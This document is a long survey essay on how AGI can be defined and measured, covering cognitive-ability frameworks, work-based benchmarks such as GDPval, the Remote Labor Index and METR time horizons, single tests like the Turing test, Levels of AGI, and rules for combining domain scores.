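In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg published a second list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew on experimental psychology, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on mental testing. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

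- Perception is taking in information from the senses, or directly from text.
- Generation is producing outputs, such as speech, text, body movements and computer actions.
- Attention is focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
- Learning is gaining new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is storing information over time and retrieving it.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and noticing one's own errors.
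- Executive functions include planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks.
- Problem solving combines several faculties to find solutions in a particular field.
- Social cognition combines them to interpret other people and respond appropriately.

This list omits speed, which is worth 10% in the other framework. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed for every faculty, but they don't treat it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They split mathematics between reasoning and problem solving rather than making it a separate faculty.

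The larger difference is how Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with people. Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent party should audit the tasks and results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile. Each estimate should include its uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

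Burnell and colleagues cite the earlier framework among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance, a weakness this procedure would fix. The comparison group is also less demanding, since its members need only have finished secondary school. But a profile does not give a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues think a system that falls behind people in any faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. They do not say that a system above the median in all ten is AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of one at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

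Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would do so, because the probability of ten coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 1,024. In people, mental abilities tend to go together. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be one in eleven. Most of the human sample would therefore have at least one of the weaknesses that count against a machine. This standard is acceptable if the aim is to compare a machine with the typical human level in each faculty, but a machine that met it would be more evenly capable than most people.

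### The contest to build the missing tests

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with invented systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. To fill the largest gaps, Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle opened a public contest, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

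*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a winning entry in the executive functions category that he built with a teammate. It consists of short games with an obvious winning strategy that changes partway through. In one game type, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. In one run, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had put five days into a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake" but kept building. In another game type, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn, spent about ten more turns rechecking bad ones, and then failed to adjust when the rules reversed. All five people who tried these battles found them trivial.

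The failures are striking because the models could describe the right move or had already found it. But Turn Bench is only a start toward the kind of test DeepMind describes. Its five testers are not a representative sample. The Qwen failure could also come from poor working memory or from inflexibility, both executive functions in DeepMind's list, so the game can detect a weakness in that faculty without identifying its cause. zxsimon was also unsure how much the wording of a prompt affected the scores.

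The results came out on 1 June 2026, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech. It names GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, as a grand prize winner, and repeats online commenters' complaints that another winning entry was AI-written. The complaints are weak evidence about that entry, and who wrote a test matters less than whether it measures what it is supposed to, which still depends on the audits and human samples that the protocol requires.

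### Whether human abilities fit machines

Both lists divide the mind into abilities that researchers identified by studying people, and the abilities of AI systems may not divide in the same way. For example, Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. According to Agüera y Arcas, language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

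The reverse also happens, when a task that measures one ability in people measures another in a machine. An adult with normal sight sees the shapes in a Raven's puzzle without effort, so the score mainly reflects reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given the same puzzles in words. The low scores on images were therefore mostly due to poor vision. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by splitting the marks between the two versions, but few of their other tests include a similar check.

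Factor analysis also detects only abilities that differ between people. An ability that all adults have to the same degree produces no correlations, and so no factor. Nobody's intelligence score depends on knowing that a dropped bottle will probably break, but a machine might not know it. Hendrycks and colleagues add questions of this kind under general knowledge. DeepMind has a better chance of finding such shared abilities because it draws on a broader range of evidence, including experiments, which can show how memory works even if it works the same way in everyone.

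Defenders of the lists can accept most of this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other tests but may not predict AI's. Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They expect some human faculties not to matter for machines, and machines to have some that people lack. On this reading, the lists are inventories of what people can do. Anyone who claims that a machine matches people in every mental ability needs such an inventory, however the machine works.

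That is a good answer to the objection that the categories are human ones, but it requires more testing. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from an hour of tests because human abilities are correlated in known ways. Without evidence of similar correlations in AI systems, a tester has to check each narrow ability directly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence of a common pattern in work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many abilities of AI models correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. This shows that larger training runs tend to improve many abilities together, but not that models have the ten separate abilities in the CHC list.

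### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain a weight of 10% because they did not know which abilities matter most in an AI system, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. Different weights would change GPT-5's total only moderately. It would fall from 57% to 52% if long-term memory storage counted double, and rise to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double instead.

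With equal weights, how much each ability counts also depends on how the list is divided. Three of the ten CHC-based domains concern memory, which gives it 30 points, while social ability has no domain of its own and is tested by scattered items on other people's beliefs, feelings and facial expressions. DeepMind treats long-term memory as one faculty and social cognition as another, so an equally weighted average over its list would give memory much less weight and social ability much more. DeepMind avoids the problem by not calculating a total. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. Other ways of combining the ten scores would penalise such a gap more heavily.

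### Physical skills and real work

The CHC-based definition deliberately leaves out movement and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This fits the ordinary view that a paralysed person is no less intelligent. But the exclusion is not entirely consistent, since the definition gives points for a natural-sounding voice, short reaction times and quick movement of a mouse pointer. DeepMind includes control of a body or robot under generation, but does not cover touch, smell or temperature in detail because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

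The list by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills, so a system could score 100% on it and be unable to stack a shelf. That omission is defensible if "AGI" means a human-level mind, but it would not have satisfied Gubrud, whose definition covered industrial and military work. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

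A system that does well on tests of the listed abilities may still do badly at office work. zxsimon points out that decades of research connect people's results on mental tests with their success at work, but that very little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly with people, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They therefore want anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job to test it on that job as well.

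## Defining AGI by the work a system can do or by a single test

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do rather than on its mental abilities. The best-known is in OpenAI's Charter, where the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used this definition in contracts. Measuring whether a system meets it requires choosing how to interpret each term.

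### The wording of the Charter

The Charter sets no measure of autonomy. Suppose a manager picks a question, collects the files, explains what the client likes, and then gets an excellent market report from an AI system. The system wrote the report without help, but the manager had already done a good part of an analyst's job.

"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker in a job or the best one, in quality, speed or cost. Many customers would prefer a slightly worse translation that costs a hundredth as much and arrives in a minute.

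"Most" in the Charter could mean just over half or nearly all, and the share could be of tasks, jobs, hours or wages. The Charter also does not exclude physical work. METR settles several of these points in its working definition, which requires an AGI to be able to do the great majority of non-physical jobs as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months.

What counts as "economically valuable work" changes over time. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did, but nobody considers those machines AGI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Remote Labor Index*. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI system that could do all current remote work without special preparation could probably do such new jobs too. The Charter does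 not require this ability, and because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a large enough collection of narrow machines might meet its wording.

OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Stanford AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI has to perform the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted researchers to work towards a single system that could learn any of these jobs through training, as a new employee does, instead of building a separate narrow program for each job.

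His test is clearer than the Charter because it counts jobs and requires only acceptable work. Still, no individual could come close to passing it completely, since nobody can be a surgeon, a translator and an electrician. The test would also miss abilities that people use outside paid work, such as raising their own children.

Other definitions use economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. Accountants and statisticians can check these results, but the results depend on laws, prices and customers as well as on what the system can do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval* that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy, so they tested AI systems directly on samples of work.

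### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval is the closest existing benchmark to the Charter's definition. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

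Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without labels, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

GPT-5.2 Pro therefore outperformed professionals on most of the tasks, as the Charter requires. But the task writers had already worked out what needed doing and supplied the context, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. GDPval also leaves out manual work, specialised company software and any communication with other people. A high score shows that a system can produce good documents from good instructions, which is a large part of many office jobs but not a whole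 job. However, the benchmark covers 44 occupations, and no individual could match the experts in all of them.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 projects that people had already been paid to do. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, music arrangements and data analysis, and took a person a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

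Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, passed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Many of the failures were basic. Some agents handed in empty files, and one produced an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better test conditions probably account for some of the increase. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

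The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI judges are still bad at using that kind of software.

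A system with a high automation rate could do commissioned digital work without help. But the index excludes projects that require contact with clients or colleagues, so the system might still be unable to tutor a student or manage a team. As with GDPval, no single freelancer could do all the work in the index.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR finds this by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures, which can be written as:

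$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 67% on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work by itself. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a system may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the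 rest.

The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to be hard for the model. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

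Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another problem. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares a long horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, because an experienced employee already knows the project and would finish faster. A horizon of several days would show that a system can carry out substantial technical projects, which most people cannot do, but not that it can do the job of a nurse or even a software manager.

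### Why the measures disagree

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but passed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone could argue from the first result that the model was close to AGI, and from the second that it was far from it.

The main reason is that the benchmarks contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index has more work in images, video, sound and 3D design, because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Its projects also take longer and contain more details that can go wrong, and one serious flaw can make a client reject the whole project.

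The length of a task predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well in programming but badly across remote work as a whole, so time horizons can't reliably predict how much remote work a system can do. About half the projects in the Remote Labor Index took people less than 11.5 hours, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would suggest that it could pass about half of them, but it passed 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects take people longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

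Newer tests have moved towards work that is harder to specify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

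The research group Epoch AI came closer to Nilsson's employment test by trying to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong (2026) adds in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are weak evidence about the whole economy, but the people marking them knew what the work was for and could distinguish a draft that earned most of the marks from one they could use.

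### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the oldest single test in 1950, as a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

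Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Students and paid online participants talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen 50% of the time. When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used internet slang, participants chose it 73% of the time. They chose it 36% of the time without those instructions, and chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

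The result shows that a language model can hold a short conversation well enough that ordinary people can't reliably tell it from a person. The large effect of the instructions suggests that much of the success came from style. To pass, a model has to hide its unusual knowledge and speed, which people never have to do. The test also leaves out most of what people can do, such as remembering a conversation a week later or finishing a project. Longer games with expert interrogators would be harder, but they would still reward imitation.

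### Making coffee and learning a job

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a physical test in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee maker, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. A robot that could do this in almost any home would have good perception, dexterity and everyday knowledge of how kitchens work. Most adults could pass easily, so the test requires no more than ordinary human ability.

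A robot could pass the coffee test without being able to read a contract or hold a conversation, while a highly intelligent system without a body would fail, as would a person who is paralysed. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra a robot arm. Pairing language models with robots is a sensible way to approach the test, although an arm fixed to a table cannot move around to find the mugs.

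Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposes a test closer to paid work in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He objects that the imitation game rewards tricks such as simulated typing errors, and that developers tune their models to published benchmarks. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the system gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs work lasting several days and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the system might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

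Ng's test would cover much of what GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, including training, conversation and correction. It also requires the system to operate ordinary desktop software, which has its own benchmarks. Its weakness is that Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must learn. A system that passes as a call-centre operator has shown that it can learn one job, which many people could also do. If judges may choose any computer-based job and compare the system with a different professional each time, hardly anyone could pass. The test would be fairer if human candidates from outside the profession got the same few days of training.

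### The ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and humour, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and their motives, including things the text only implies.
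3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
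8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The threshold is eight of the ten tasks, and the AGI Society describes reaching it as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. It would show unusual breadth, since no single skill covers films, law, programming and mathematics. But most of the tasks end in a written product, and none requires physical work, a long working relationship or memory that lasts for months. In 2022 Marcus had offered Elon Musk a similar bet that did include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, an extension of Wozniak's test.

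The tasks on the list also vary widely in difficulty. Most adults can follow a film or learn a game. Lawyers, programmers and mathematicians could do the fifth, sixth and tenth tasks, though few people could do more than one of them. The seventh, eighth and ninth are beyond almost everyone. A system that did all the other seven tasks would still be one short of eight, so it would also have to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. Probably no human has ever met this standard.

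## Setting the pass mark and combining the scores

The Marcus–Brundage bet weights its ten tasks equally and sets the pass mark at eight. Any test of AGI needs a rule like this for turning separate results into one verdict, and the rule must settle whether great strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Most definitions leave part of the rule out.

### Levels of AGI

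Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023), has several pass marks instead of one. Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and related ideas, including Turing's, Gubrud's and OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It need not be conscious or think like a person.
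2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.
4. Judge what the system could do, even if nobody has put it to work. Laws or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
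6. Describe stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

The result is a grid with six levels of performance and two of generality, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
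| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they counted as "Emerging AGI" because they were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. "Emerging" here is the name of a level and does not refer to emergent abilities.

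Level 1 requires very little. Someone who knows no Finnish can't translate a Finnish contract at all, so almost any translation is better than an unskilled person's. Calling a system "Emerging AGI" therefore mostly means that it is broad. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. With these levels, two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can at least name the level they mean.

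The grid is less useful for measuring breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to its treatment of generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it. An agent at the top degree can do the entire range of human mental tasks in every field. In the original grid, a system that can do all of these tasks and one that fails at a sizeable minority could both count as general.

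Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which also has six levels. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the second, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. The next three levels are a consultant that summarises documents on request, a collaborator that helps set goals, and an expert that leads the work while people guide it. At the highest level, AI is an agent that works entirely by itself. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less, just as someone might drive a self-driving car by hand for pleasure. On this view, a system that only answers questions could be AGI, which the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to rule out. Aguilera Briones credits the framework with being explicit about this.

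Principles 4 and 5 can lead to different ratings for the same system. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it could make better pictures than most people can draw. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since many users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Anyone reporting a level should therefore say whether skilled operators or ordinary users ran the test.

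### Which humans to compare with

Levels of AGI compares a system on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is writing English, for example, only people fluent in English count. The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a system programs as well as the median programmer. It then outperforms half the programmers and everyone who can't program, which is 95% of all adults. The system would be rated Competent compared with programmers and Expert compared with all adults.

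Comparing a system with skilled programmers is the better way to judge whether it could do a programmer's job, because employers hire programmers for their skill. But the comparison group changes with every task, which makes the standard for a general system far higher than it looks. A Competent AGI would have to perform at least as well as the average member of most non-physical professions. No one person could do that, just as no one person could pass Nilsson's employment test.

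To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult, not "a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills". *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a good argument for this choice. It assumes that people have general intelligence, and if they do, a standard that every individual fails can't be the minimum for having it. That standard may still be right for a different claim, such as that one system could replace the staff of any office.

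The median adult is an easier standard to meet, and in specialist fields it is often too easy to be informative. A system that knows more law than the median adult may still give terrible legal advice. The median adult is a sensible standard for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as following a conversation or remembering an appointment, because they have no separate profession to compare with.

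It is hard to prove that a system outperforms all humans. Even if it beats 300 people picked at random, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the population would beat it, and 1% of all adults is tens of millions of people. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the human sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Their highest example is instead the 99th percentile. Chess testers can avoid the problem because they know who the best players are, but there is no comparable ranking for skills such as understanding other people.

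### What "most tasks" requires

Once testers have chosen the people, they must decide what share of the tasks the system has to pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and they still count as generally intelligent. They hesitate to name a figure, which they call an open research question.

A percentage also depends on how tasks are counted. Translation might be one task, or a hundred if each pair of languages counts separately. A system that translates well but cannot read a map would pass a larger share of the longer list with the same abilities. Majumdar's formula solves this in theory by giving every task a probability, but nobody has a list of all human mental tasks from which to calculate the probabilities.

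Sampling works if people first agree on a limited pool, such as the tasks in a particular set of office jobs. If testers draw 200 tasks at random and the system passes 180, its true pass rate is probably between 86% and 94%. That would clearly meet a pass mark of 80%, but testers would need a bigger sample to judge whether it meets a pass mark of 90%. The result would apply only to those jobs.

For AGI as a whole, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They think the remaining failures will eventually be so specialised that they no longer matter in practice. They also write that showing a system is not AGI at some level simply requires finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. That isn't enough, because they allow a system to fail some tasks. One failure would rule a system out only if the pass mark were 100%. With a lower pass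 mark, the critic has to show that the failures are common or that the missing ability is essential.

A living benchmark also needs someone to run it. Aguilera Briones points out that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choice of benchmarks, and that these decisions remain linked to the laboratory that wrote it. New tasks are needed to stop developers from training for the test, but whoever adds them can make the pass mark harder or easier to reach without changing the stated percentage.

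### Three ways to combine ten scores

Suppose testers have scored a system from 0 to 100 in each of ten domains and want a single number. Most of the obvious methods are cases of one formula, the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\dots+s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the others are.

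Take a system A that scores 72 in all ten domains, and a system B that scores 80 in nine and 0 in the tenth. Their arithmetic means are the same:

$$\frac{10 \times 72}{10} = 72 \qquad\qquad \frac{9 \times 80 + 0}{10} = 72$$

Their geometric means are not:

$$\left(72^{10}\right)^{1/10} = 72 \qquad\qquad \left(80^{9} \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

A third system, C, is the same as B except that it scores 1 in its weakest domain.

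| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 in all ten | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| B | 80 in nine, 0 in one | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80 in nine, 1 in one | 72.1 | 52 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 70, A passes under every rule and B passes only under the average. Comparing B with C shows a weakness of the geometric mean. C scores one point more than B in one domain, which raises the geometric mean from 0 to 52, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

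Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores using the arithmetic mean and set the pass mark for AGI at 100%. The method of averaging makes no difference at that mark, because scores capped at 100% can average 100% only if every score is 100%. It does matter for any lower pass mark and for claims about progress, such as that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average makes uneven systems look too general. Rather than pick one value of *p*, he averages the results for all values from −1 to 1:

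$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve", since the integral is the area under a graph of $M_p$ against *p*. It equals the ordinary average if a system scores the same in every domain, and is lower otherwise. Fourati did not use the minimum score alone because it changes only when the weakest domain improves, so it would not show progress in the other domains.

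He applied the measure to the domain scores Hendrycks and colleagues had published. GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%. The 58% was GPT-5's total in the first version of their paper.

GPT-5's low coherence score mainly reflects its zero in long-term memory storage, rather than its abilities in general. When Fourati simulated a model with 30% in that domain and GPT-5's scores in the other nine, the ordinary average rose from 58% to 61%, but the coherence score rose from 24% to about 55%.

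GPT-5's score also depends on how zeros are handled. The formula doesn't work with zeros when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces them with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%. One hundredth is not obviously a worse choice, since a test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish a system that is right 1% of the time from one that is never right.

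Fourati's comparison with ARC-AGI-2 is weak support for his measure. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on that benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are different quantities, and there are so many benchmarks that almost any figure will be close to a score on one of them. In the results Fourati cites, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on a mathematics competition and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens.

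He also combined 17 ordinary benchmarks in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, close to its plain average of 72%. The gap is small partly because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers something days later. A strict rule lowers the score only for weaknesses that are tested, and Fourati accepts that any such total describes only the abilities its benchmarks cover.

### Can one ability make up for another?

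The argument against letting high scores offset low ones is that abilities depend on one another. Someone who can't hold a few facts in mind will have trouble reasoning about them, even if their logic is good. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. They use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength to cover for a missing ability, such as relying on very long inputs in place of long-term memory. Processing those inputs takes a lot of computation, and the substitute fails when the job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

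Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for this kind of dependence in language models. They gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compared two statistical explanations of the results. In the compensatory explanation, a model's abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In the non-compensatory explanation, the model must succeed at every part of a problem, so its chances of success on each part multiply. A model with a 90% chance on one part of a two-part problem and a 20% chance on the other would then solve only 18% of such problems.

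The non-compensatory explanation fitted best, with one ability for working out what a single action changes and another for working out which situations are reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the handling of single actions but did little for reachability. The non-compensatory version was only slightly more accurate, correctly predicting 86.1% of results not used to fit it, compared with 84.7% for the compensatory version. The experiment covers only two abilities within planning, so it can't show that hearing and mathematics limit each other in the same way.

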